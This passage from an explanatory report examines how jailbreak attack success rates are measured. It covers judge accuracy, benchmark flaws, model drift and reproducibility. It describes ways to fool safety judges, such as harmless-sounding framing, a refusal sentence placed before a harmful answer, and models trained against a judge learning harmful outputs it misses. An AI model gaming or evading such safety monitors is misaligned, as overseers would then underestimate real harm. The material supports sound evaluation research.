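Huang, Zhang and colleagues built their test set by sending 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o-mini and removing the responses that contained obvious refusal phrases. They labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the model had understood the request and given a complete, clear answer.

The table shows seven of the eight judges. Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of flagged responses that really are successes. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

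| Judge | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal words, then Meta's Llama Guard classifier | 0% | – | 77.9% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 25.7% | 69.2% | 80.9% | 8% |
| HarmBench instructions, prompted model | 80.8% | 52.7% | 79.7% | 34% |
| HarmBench trained classifier | 84.9% | 53.4% | 80.3% | 35% |
| CodeAttack, a score for breaking OpenAI's policy | 72.6% | 46.1% | 75.2% | 35% |
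| PastTense, a score for harm and compliance | 75.3% | 39.9% | 69.4% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 29.1% | 92% |

The eighth judge prompts a model to decide whether the response answers the request, and it identified none of the successful attacks. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because the attack failed in 78% of the responses. The judge with Llama Guard never reported a success and was still 78% accurate, which is higher than some judges that identified most of the jailbreaks. The judge used in JailbreakRadar, a survey of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues, could explain some of the high scores that the survey found even for unchanged requests.

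Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of success. A judge that looks for any policy breach can correctly flag a partial answer under its own definition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also ran most of the judges on GPT-4o-mini, whatever model the original papers had used. Their own judge, which removes text irrelevant to the request before grading the rest, was 97.3% accurate, but they designed it around the same definition they used for the labels.

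Prompted judges also missed many successes in a June 2026 test on 596 human-labelled responses, which came from the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three prompted models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Precision times the reported ASR gives the share of responses that are both flagged and successful, and so does recall times $\alpha$. Therefore

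$$\frac{\text{ASR}}{\alpha} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

On these responses, the classifier's estimate would be about 17% higher than the true rate, while the estimate from the prompted model with the lowest recall would be less than a tenth of the true rate.

The same test checked how easily the judges could be fooled. Harmless-sounding framing around unchanged harmful text reversed the prompted judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the start did so in 39% to 88%. Such framing fooled the classifier at most 6.7% of the time, though a gradient attack with access to its internals reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. A developer could therefore lower a model's ASR under a prompted judge by training the model to apologise before giving a harmful answer.

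### Counting points instead of successes

The scoring method in GuidedBench gives the judge a checklist for each request. The checklist names the details and steps that a useful answer would contain, 4.3 of them on average, and the judge only has to say whether each one is present. For the film studio, the points might be the murderer's name, the motive, the clue that gives the murderer away and the final scene. A response that reveals only the name would score 25%. The overall ASR is the average of these scores:

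$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{points covered in response } i}{\text{points on checklist } i}$$

Huang, Wang and colleagues report that some jailbreaks with claimed ASRs above 90% did far worse on GuidedBench, where the best method reached only about 30%. GuidedBench gives partial credit, so the drop doesn't mean that two thirds of the claimed successes were false. If every response covered 30% of its checklist, the GuidedBench score would be 30%, while the ASR would be 100% under a judge that counted any useful content as a success. The requests and target models also differed from those in the original papers. GuidedBench uses only requests that its main target models refuse without a jailbreak, and it grades only the first 512 tokens of each response, so it may miss later points.

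A better test of the judges is to run them on the same failed responses. Among responses that merely reworded the request, a list of refusal phrases wrongly counted 87.6% as successes, a model given HarmBench's instructions 63.6%, and the checklist 5.2%. This comparison still favours the checklist somewhat, because a language model had picked out the failures partly by their lack of useful details or steps, which the checklist also checks for.

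Other judges also missed harm that the checklist caught. Responses to PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, often contained disclaimers or were framed as educational, and prompted judges tended to mark them as harmless. The choice of grading model also mattered less with the checklist. When Huang, Wang and colleagues had three models grade the same responses, the variance between the models' scores was at least 76% lower with the checklist than with the other scoring systems. But someone has to write a checklist for every request, and a harmful answer that takes an unexpected route may cover few of the points. All points also count equally, so an answer gets the same credit for the murderer's name as for the final scene.

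### The "coin flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that automated judges do only slightly better than chance when researchers use them to evaluate attacks. The audit covers 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five kinds of attack, including plain repeated requests. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of them, and workers hired through the platform Labelbox rated the rest after passing a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

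The researchers labelled only responses that a trained version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, so these 6,642 responses were not a random sample. They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of them, chosen so that half had been labelled harmful for each combination of model and attack. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

Accuracy on the responses StrongREJECT flags as harmful is very different from accuracy over all responses. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 800 are clear refusals that every judge gets right. StrongREJECT flags the other 200, and a second judge is right about half of those. The second judge's accuracy is 50% on the flagged responses but 90% overall. Testing only on flagged responses especially lowers the scores of judges that resemble StrongREJECT. A judge that agreed with it on every response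 would mark the whole test set as harmful and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on the other responses.

The audit also swaps two percentages. It gives the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is only 21.6% of 6,642. The error must be in the percentages rather than the counts, because the audit reports that the number of responses falls at each step from 1 to 5, so the top three ratings could make up at most 60% of the total, not 78%.

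Once the reversed percentages are corrected, people considered only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful to be so. This is better evidence against the judge than the coin-flip figure. The raters weren't especially strict, since they counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Such false positives inflate the attack success rate, so the audit gives good reason to doubt results that rest on StrongREJECT alone, at least for similar models and attacks.

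Precision was much higher in *Break Me If You Can* (2026), where people confirmed 94.2% of the responses that a majority of three prompted models had flagged. Precision depends on how often the attack works as well as on the judge. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 has a precision of 75% if half of all responses are successes, but only 14% if 5% are. In both papers, people labelled only flagged responses, so neither shows how many successes the judges missed.

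This also limits the March audit's correction, which multiplies the ASR by the precision. For one response per goal, the result is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, which leaves out the successes that the judge missed. In the earlier example with model A, it gives 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, although the true rate is 0.50. If a goal has several flagged responses, the corrected rate can be much too low. At 22% precision, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is a real success is 71%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason.

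Using several judges may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that all the other judges in the audit got wrong.

### Searching against the judge

A judge's false positives matter more when an attack gets many tries, because rare mistakes add up in the same way as rare successes. The audit calls this implicit judge hacking, since the attack benefits from the judge's mistakes without being designed to cause them. The random alteration attack, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported ASR in the audit's main example but the lowest after the correction for precision. The correction may be too harsh on this kind of attack, so the new ranking is also uncertain, but the original one clearly depended on StrongREJECT's mistakes.

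Other attacks use a judge's scores to guide the search, so they may find prompts that exploit flaws in the judge. Suppose the film studio's judge counts the ending as revealed whenever a response contains the murderer's name and the word "killer". The search could then find a prompt that makes the chatbot list the whole cast as possible killers. The judge would record a success, although the user wouldn't have learned who the murderer is.

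The audit included GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback. Across several attacks, human ratings of the responses' harmfulness barely changed as the search went on. This suggests that further optimisation doesn't make answers more harmful. But people rated only flagged responses, so the ratings don't show whether the search reduced the number of refusals.

The risk is greatest when the same judge guides the search and decides the final result, as in *ATTCK-R*. Nguyen and colleagues disclose a similar overlap, having used Qwen3-30B both to grade responses and to help run two of the attacks. One of these, which uses Qwen3 to reword requests persuasively, had an average ASR of 52.7% with Qwen3 as the judge and 6.7% with a trained classifier. But PAIR, whose search Qwen3 guided, scored 20.7% with Qwen3 as the judge and 46.0% with the classifier. Using the same model for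 both roles therefore doesn't always raise the score, and the experiment doesn't isolate its effect in either case.

Using a separate judge for the final verdict helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that chooses which response the judge sees. In the Generation Exploitation experiment, the designers trained both models in the same way. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a version of the experiment with a single model doing both jobs, the attack success rate was only modestly higher.

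### Defences that contain their own judge

The same overlap can make a defence look perfect. Suppose a developer adds a filter that replaces every response flagged by judge $J$ with a refusal, and then uses $J$ to measure the ASR. Every response that $J$ then scores is either a refusal or one it has already passed as harmless. If $J$ gives the same response the same verdict each time and doesn't flag refusals, the measured ASR is 0% by construction.

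The true success rate is the share of successes that the judge misses:

$$\alpha_{\text{defended}} = \alpha\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

If attacks succeed 50% of the time without the filter and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76, attacks still succeed 12% of the time with the filter, even though the measured attack success rate is 0%. The measured rate would also be 0% if the judge detected no successful attacks, while the true rate would remain 50%.

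The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested came close to this, because both the filter and the scoring looked for exact matches. Training can create a weaker version of the problem. If a developer rewards a model for responses that a judge marks as harmless, and later measures its ASR with the same judge, the model may have learned to produce harmful responses that the judge misses, as well as to avoid harm.

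### Why researchers still use automated judges

Many experiments have no practical alternative to an automated judge. An attack that makes 10,000 tries on each of 100 requests produces a million responses. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, and much of the text would be unpleasant to read. An automated judge also makes it easy to regrade old responses when someone proposes a better definition of success.

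*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) gives a more favourable picture than the March audit. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general language models with five kinds of instructions on eight grading tasks. The best combination, GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step, reached an F1 score of 0.96 against human labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). When they graded everything five times with the 12 best models, the verdicts matched at least 95.5% of the time.

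However, only 34 of their 534 examples were attempted jailbreaks. Other tasks included spotting personal information and deciding whether two statements meant the same thing. One person wrote all the labels. The researchers dropped three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the harmful examples. When they asked a model to review its own verdict, the results got worse for nearly every combination of model and instructions.

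In GuidedBench, which is closer to the jailbreak setting, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97.1% of the 700 responses and with the other on 94.9%, while the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%. An automated judge can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, at least when it has specific questions to answer.

Researchers can also check an automated judge on part of the data. *TRAP* (2026), an attack paper, compares verdicts from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and HarmBench's classifier with labels from three people who couldn't see the verdicts. It also runs each baseline attack's original judge, so readers can see whether the new method's lead depends on which judge is used.

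## Target models and test prompts

Two papers can use the same attack, attempt budget and judge and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs) because their target models or test prompts differ.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 30 published jailbreaks into modules for a single testing program. On average, their versions' ASRs were close to the published ones. They then ran all 30 on ten models, using harmful requests from the popular AdvBench list and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows three of the ten models, all made by OpenAI.

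| Target model | Mean ASR | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

An attack's success rate can range from 0% to 100% depending on the target model. One of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B but succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-5.1 and 100% against Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model.

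The mean success rates make GPT-OSS-120B look safer than it would be against someone who can choose an attack. Fifteen of the 30 attacks never worked on it and only five reached 20%, but one of those five reached 82%. The gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-OSS-120B is 70 points on average, but only 18 points when each model faces the attack that works best on it. Fang and colleagues also ran each attack with its published settings rather than adapting it to the newer models, so even the strongest attack's result may understate what an attacker could achieve.

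The target can also change which kind of attack looks better. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many random variations averaged 50.9%, while those that use the target's responses to improve the prompt averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, at 45.0% and 71.5% respectively. Attempt budgets differed between attacks, but each attack kept the same settings across models, so the budgets alone don't explain the reversal. The judge's mistakes could explain it if they differed enough between the two models.

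Huang, Wang and colleagues found similar reversals with GuidedBench, which scores each response against a checklist. The table shows four of their ten attacks.

| Target model | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | DRA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 20.7% | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.7% | 36.7% | 27.8% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
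| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 37.7% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| Average | 13.8% | 19.7% | 12.4% | 8.6% |

PAIR scored far better than GPTFuzzer on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reverse was true on GPT-4 Turbo, so testing only one of these models would give a misleading ranking. Averages can also mislead when they cover different models. GCG needs gradients, so it could run only on the two Llama models, where it averaged 8.6% and DRA averaged 4.0%. DRA's overall average is higher, at 12.4%, because it includes three other models.

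### Why papers attack old models

For each attack, Fang and colleagues took the newest GPT model from the main results of the original paper. Six of the papers appeared between October and December 2025, after GPT-5 became available in August. In five of them that model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and in the sixth it was GPT-4.1. In a paper from August 2025 it was GPT-4, which dates from March 2023.

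This is a small sample, and the rule would miss newer models made by other companies or mentioned only in an appendix. But old targets are common elsewhere too. Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, still appears in 2026 papers, including the repeated-request experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Some teams, such as He and colleagues, test recent models, but the newest model tested in a July 2026 version of *Jailbreak Foundry* was GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

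One of several plausible explanations is that researchers want their results to be comparable with earlier papers. Huang, Wang and colleagues suspect this is also why researchers keep using the same test sets and judges.

Cost and access both favour small open models. PAIR, one of the cheaper attacks, can need 60 responses from the target and 60 from a helper model for each request, and attacks like GCG can't run without the model's weights. Researchers who run a model on their own computer also avoid the risk of a suspended account. That risk does less to explain why researchers use GPT-4o, since it is a commercial model with the same risk.

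Old models also give higher success rates. The 30 attacks averaged 74.5% on GPT-4o, 45 points more than on GPT-5.1, so a team could report a much higher rate without improving its attack. The figures don't show that anyone chose a target for this reason, and some researchers deliberately avoid easy targets. Huang, Wang and colleagues left out the open model Mixtral because it failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench's requests even without a jailbreak.

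Tests on an old model can show that one attack beats another on that model, but they are much weaker evidence about current systems. The paper that introduced TAP reported an attack success rate of 94% on GPT-4o, but Fang and colleagues measured 0% on GPT-5.1.

### Models that change between tests

Results on the newest commercial model can be hard to check, because the company can retrain the model, edit its hidden instructions or add a filter without renaming it or telling anyone. Suppose a team jailbreaks the film studio's chatbot on 60% of requests in March, and another team manages only 20% in April. The studio may have fixed the weakness, or the second team may have made a mistake, and neither team can go back to the March version to find out. Publishing the attack can cause such a change, because the studio can read the paper and train its chatbot to resist the attack.

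Such differences are hard to interpret. For example, He et al. measured an ASR of 50% for TAP on GPT-5, while Fang et al. measured 0% for TAP on GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have made the later model more resistant, but the two teams also used different requests and setups.

Some companies offer dated versions of their models, which makes experiments easier to repeat. Huang, Wang and colleagues, for instance, specify the 20 June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a company can withdraw an old version, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. The other models used in an attack can become unavailable too. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt one attack, they had to replace its default helper model because the original provider was no longer available.

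The definition of a successful attack can also change. A survey of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues drew its requests partly from OpenAI's usage policy, which OpenAI has revised several times since. A response that broke the policy then might be acceptable now.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe another way a repeated test can mislead. If developers add a public test set to a model's training data, the next version may score better on that set without becoming safer in general. Comparing the two versions' scores would then no longer show whether safety had improved, even though the requests and procedure were the same.

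A comparison between attacks in the same paper is more likely to stay valid after the model changes than a single ASR is, provided that the team ran both attacks on the same version at about the same time. This advantage disappears if the team copied the older attack's score from its original paper. Open models avoid the problem because their weights stay fixed, so researchers often have to choose between testing a current model and running an experiment that others can repeat.

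### Repetitive requests

AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. At least 23 of the 37 jailbreak papers surveyed by Huang, Wang and colleagues used all or part of it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticise its requests as highly repetitive and report similar problems in other datasets. HarmfulQA, for example, includes 20 requests that all ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful purpose. JailbreakBench partly overlaps with AdvBench, so good results on one do not independently confirm good results on the other.

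Repeating a request in the test set gives it too much weight. If 40 of the film studio's 100 test requests are rewordings of "Who is the murderer?", a developer who fixes only that question could lower the ASR by up to 40 percentage points.

It also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. If $n$ requests come in groups of $m$ similar ones, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of unrelated requests that would be equally informative:

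$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If AdvBench consisted of groups of ten with $\rho = 0.5$, its 520 requests would be worth about 95. These values are invented, but they show how much even partial repetition can matter.

### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

The survey by Junjie Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. When they sent each request once without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% counted as successes, depending on the model. In some categories the figure was between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless. The adult-content category, for instance, included questions about how to use adult dating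 apps and how subscription websites charge their customers.

They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged one request a clear violation, seven borderline, and two clearly acceptable. Several began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully say yes without doing what the policy forbids. When asked for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, Llama 3 gave a basic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the one clear violation.

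The survey concluded that models were especially vulnerable on political activities, with ASRs above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading. The policy also forbids "facilitating" political campaigning, so a strict reader could include the borderline requests and accept eight of the ten as valid. But an ASR is poor evidence that a model breaks the policy if the number of valid requests behind it could be anywhere from one to eight.

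Harmless requests distort comparisons as well as raising the total. If a model answers every harmless request, the judge counts each answer as a success, and harmless requests make up a share $h$ of the list, then

$$\text{ASR} = h + (1-h)\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the requests that are really harmful. With $h = 0.3$, attacks that succeed on 20% and 40% of harmful requests would score 44% and 58%, so a difference of 20 points would shrink to 14. A model that refuses harmless requests would also score lower and look safer, although it would only be less useful.

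Comparing categories is also difficult because nobody checks that their requests are equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They think a comparison would make sense if the requests in each category came from what people ask a deployed system, because it would then show where the system misbehaves most often.

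### What GuidedBench found in six test sets

Huang, Wang and colleagues reviewed about 18,000 pairs of questions and responses from six existing test sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They found four kinds of defect:

- Models don't refuse some of the questions even without a jailbreak, so an answer proves nothing about the attack.
- Some questions come in a translation or with an invented scenario. These changes are jailbreaks in themselves, so a test that includes them can't isolate the effect of the attack being tested.
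- Other questions sound malicious only because of a word such as "illegally". If the word is removed, the question becomes harmless but has the same answer.
- Some are too broad to have a definite answer. If a user asks the film studio's chatbot for "secrets", a judge can't tell which secrets would count.

The researchers kept 200 of the 1,823 questions in the six sets and reworded most of those 200. They wanted a test of about the usual size, so the 1,623 questions they dropped were not necessarily all defective. They don't say how common each defect was.

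To address the first defect, the main part of GuidedBench uses 180 questions that all the main target models refuse. This excludes any harmful question that one of these models answered freely, so the test can't detect the most basic safety failures.

The remaining 20 questions cover topics that only some models refuse to discuss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all restrict financial advice in their policies, for example, but only Meta's models refused the questions about it. Whether an answer from one of the other models counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the standard is the company's written policy or the model's normal behaviour. Beyer and colleagues see a related problem in AdvBench, which includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They would limit test sets to requests that nearly all developers consider harmful.

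The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal need the same scrutiny. Beyer and colleagues give "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" as a good example, because it sounds violent but is obviously innocent. They reject a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly so the user can learn the warning signs, because a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse it.

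### Small samples

Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items, and many papers test on only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, giving an ASR of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. For an ASR near 50%, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 14 points either way with 50 requests, 10 points with 100 and 4 points with 520. These margins cover only sampling error, not the defects described above.

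Small test sets can leave results uncertain. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company's o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the public test results by counting pixels in a chart. Of 250 harmless requests, o1 handled 232 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the public data didn't establish that o1 was better on harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because it also rested on larger internal test sets. They treated the two results as separate samples, although both models answered the same requests. A paired test, which uses only the requests where the models' results differ, might have given a clearer answer.

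Huang, Wang and colleagues defend using a sample of 200 questions. They resampled their results and found that the 95% confidence interval for an attack's score was 6.2 points wide on average. They consider this precise enough because, they say, attacks typically differ by more than 10 points. But in their own averages, no two attacks ranked next to each other are more than 6.5 points apart. This sample is therefore large enough to separate the best attacks from the worst, but not to settle the order of similar ones.

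Small samples are enough for some claims. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a random sample, the 95% interval for its true success rate starts at about 93%, which is enough to show that a defence fails on requests of that kind. Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets make research faster and affordable for university teams, but they object that papers often don't list the requests in a subset or explain how they were chosen. The next team then has to rerun every older attack on its own selection.

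### Formatting and numerical precision

Two teams can also get different results from the same model and the same requests because of details that papers rarely mention. A chat model expects its input in a format called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each message begins and ends. Llama 2 also starts every response with a space token. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests, the ASR after 250 steps was 91% when they handled this token correctly and 63% when they didn't. Mishandling the token produces no error message, and the token is invisible in the finished text, so a team could easily mistake the lower ASR for robustness.

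They then changed one setting at a time in an attack on Llama 3.1 8B, again with 100 requests.

| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

The filter removes prompts that a real user couldn't type, such as those containing the special markers, because they fall outside the threat model of an ordinary chat user. A looser filter made almost no difference here. Storing the weights with 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory but makes the model's calculations less precise. It lowered the ASR by 6 points from the reference setup. Beyer and colleagues report a drop of 14 points because they compare it with the 85% result, which also used a different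 chat template.

With 100 requests, a difference of 6 or 8 points could be due to chance. The 30-point drop without a system prompt and the 28-point difference from the space token are too large for chance to explain, and both are bigger than the improvements that many attack papers report.

Some test sets also affect the result through the target answers they supply. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its response with a set phrase of agreement, usually taken from the test set. Beyer and colleagues gave 25 models a harmless request and found that some were far less likely than others to begin with such a phrase. These models are harder for GCG to attack and may look safer than they are. Defence designers can also train a model against the same phrases the test uses. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, resisted other attacks that aim for those phrases fairly well, but remained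 vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

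## Whether published results reproduce and can be compared

Researchers may be able to reproduce an attack success rate (ASR) but not compare it with ASRs from other studies. Suppose the film studio's judge counts the ending as revealed whenever a response mentions the gardener. A second team that repeats the experiment with the same model, requests and judge will get the same inflated ASR. But neither team could fairly rank the attack against one that a third team tested with a stricter judge.

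### Rebuilding 30 jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from 26 papers. One agent read the paper, and the original code if it was public, and wrote a plan. A second agent turned the plan into a program, and a third checked the program against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues then tried to match the conditions of one main result from each paper, including the target model, the requests, the settings and, where feasible, the judge.

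The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Fourteen were higher, fourteen were lower and two were the same, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the average. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of their published figures, and six differed by more than 10.

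A typical difference of about 6 points is small for this kind of experiment. The published attack success rates average 84%. If two teams each tested an attack with that success rate on 50 randomly chosen requests, their results would differ by an average of about 6 points through chance alone. The experiment therefore gives no sign that attack papers commonly misreport their results.

Three of the printed differences don't match the ASRs beside them:

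| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Printed difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| RTS-Attack | 96.2% | 92.0% | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −6.3 | −9.5 |

These errors hardly matter. The average of +0.26 already agrees with the ASRs, and correcting the three rows raises the average size of the differences only from 5.7 to 5.9 points.

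Although the average difference was near zero, the 15 attacks with published attack success rates of 90% or more came out an average of 3.2 points lower than published, and the other 15 came out 3.7 points higher. One would expect this if luck had contributed to the highest published figures, although a success rate near 100% also has little room to rise.

### Repairs and substitutions

Fang and colleagues rechecked a rebuilt attack only if its attack success rate fell more than 10 percentage points short of the published one. Another agent then looked for mistakes and got one chance to fix them. Six attacks went through this repair, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the average for all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published figures instead of slightly above them.

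Mistakes can make a rebuilt attack score too high as well as too low, so checking only disappointing results can miss errors. The largest difference was for an attack called SATA-MLM, which scored 20 points higher in Fang and colleagues' version than in the original paper. They attribute this partly to their version's stronger retries, so they weren't testing quite the same attack.

For three attacks, they also replaced the human judges used in the original papers with GPT-4o in the rebuilt versions. One ASR rose by 2 points and the others fell by 4.2 and 6 points. These results are close to the published ones, but they don't show whether a second group of people would have reached the same verdicts.

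The result also depends on which model plans the reimplementation. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planning agent's model with Kimi K2.5, the attack success rate of the GTA attack fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planning agent, it was 94%. A researcher who saw only the 46% might have concluded that the original paper was wrong, when the plan was at fault.

ISA had the largest remaining shortfall, with an attack success rate that stayed 16 points below the published figure even though its core logic already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect that details such as message formatting and the response length limit explain the gap. A shortfall of this size is therefore weak evidence against a paper unless someone can trace its cause.

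### How much the original code helps

Fang and colleagues used agents to rebuild five of the attacks twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper and the original code. The average attack success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Access to the code added about 5 percentage points for two of the attacks, but 48.6 for GTA. The agents read the code without running it, so the improvement came from details such as default settings and retry rules.

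Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because their rebuilt versions had beaten the published ASRs by the widest margins, which helps explain why the average with code is 9 points above the published average. In the full set of 30, the 22 attacks with public code averaged 2.0 points above their published ASRs, and the eight without it averaged 4.5 points below.

Many papers don't provide code. Chu and colleagues looked for official code for 382 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model making things up), and found it for only 44%. Code is more often available for well-known attacks. Of the 34 jailbreaks in a table compiled by Xu and colleagues, 28 have open-source code.

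A result on a commercial model may not last, even with the code and the exact prompts. The JailbreakBench team released the successful prompts from its benchmark tests. Before the release, prompts from the gradient attack GCG had worked on GPT-3.5 between 44% and 50% of the time, depending on where the requests came from. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG's ASR on GPT models fell to about 5% afterwards, and suspects that OpenAI had patched the weakness. By comparison, random variation in the tests on other models changed the ASR by at most 3 percentage points.

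### What shared benchmarks fix

Researchers can make results easier to compare by testing on a shared benchmark, which keeps some of the conditions the same. The best-known benchmarks are RobustBench for image classifiers, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench for language models.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | The test images, the limit on the change and the standard attack | Whether an attack tailored to the model would do better |
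| HarmBench | The requests and a trained judge | How much searching each attack may do |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, a set of target models, their settings and a judge | How much searching each attack may do, and how newer models would perform |

RobustBench comes closest to a fair ranking. It tests every model with AutoAttack and discourages defences that would make AutoAttack unreliable, such as those that add randomness. But the scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the order may be wrong. If AutoAttack leaves one model with 60% accuracy and another with 58%, a better attack might reduce the first to 50% and the second only to 57%, reversing their order.

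Papers on language models often evaluate the attack itself, so a benchmark can't simply supply one. HarmBench and JailbreakBench instead standardise the requests and the judging, which removes some large differences between papers. On the open model Vicuna, for example, PAIR succeeded on 83% of the requests that JailbreakBench took from AdvBench but only 58% of those written for JailbreakBench. A team that tested only on AdvBench could report a much higher success rate for the same attack.

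Neither JailbreakBench nor HarmBench gives every attack the same number of attempts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sorted 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries to the target. They used JailbreakBench's requests and HarmBench's judge, and they also sent the original requests unchanged, with the same number of tries.

This baseline showed that some attacks did worse than sending the request unchanged. On GPT-4o, three well-known role-play prompts never worked, while the unchanged requests succeeded 7% of the time with the same five tries. But the groups' budgets ranged from 5 to 80 queries, so even Luo and Han's results don't give one ranking of all 19 attacks. The order within a group also depended on the target model. An attack called DSN scored 97% on Llama 2 and 30% on Llama 3, while another, called Adaptive, scored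 2% on Llama 2 and 100% on Llama 3.

Researchers were still using all three benchmarks in 2026, although often only in part. Bunzel's comparison of clean accuracy drew on RobustBench's models, and Luo and Han combined parts of JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Some of the benchmarks' contents were old by then. The RobustBench models that Bunzel collected for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit were no newer than 2024. When Chu and colleagues inspected JailbreakBench's archive for their March 2026 paper, its responses came from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. HarmBench's judge, which recent studies still use, is a classifier built on Llama 2.

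The JailbreakBench archive holds 1,803 responses, 940 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues criticise the designers for publishing the responses without a warning or any control on who can download them. Publishing them also lets other researchers regrade them with a better judge, which they can't do if a paper reports only an attack success rate.

### A matched test of 20 attacks

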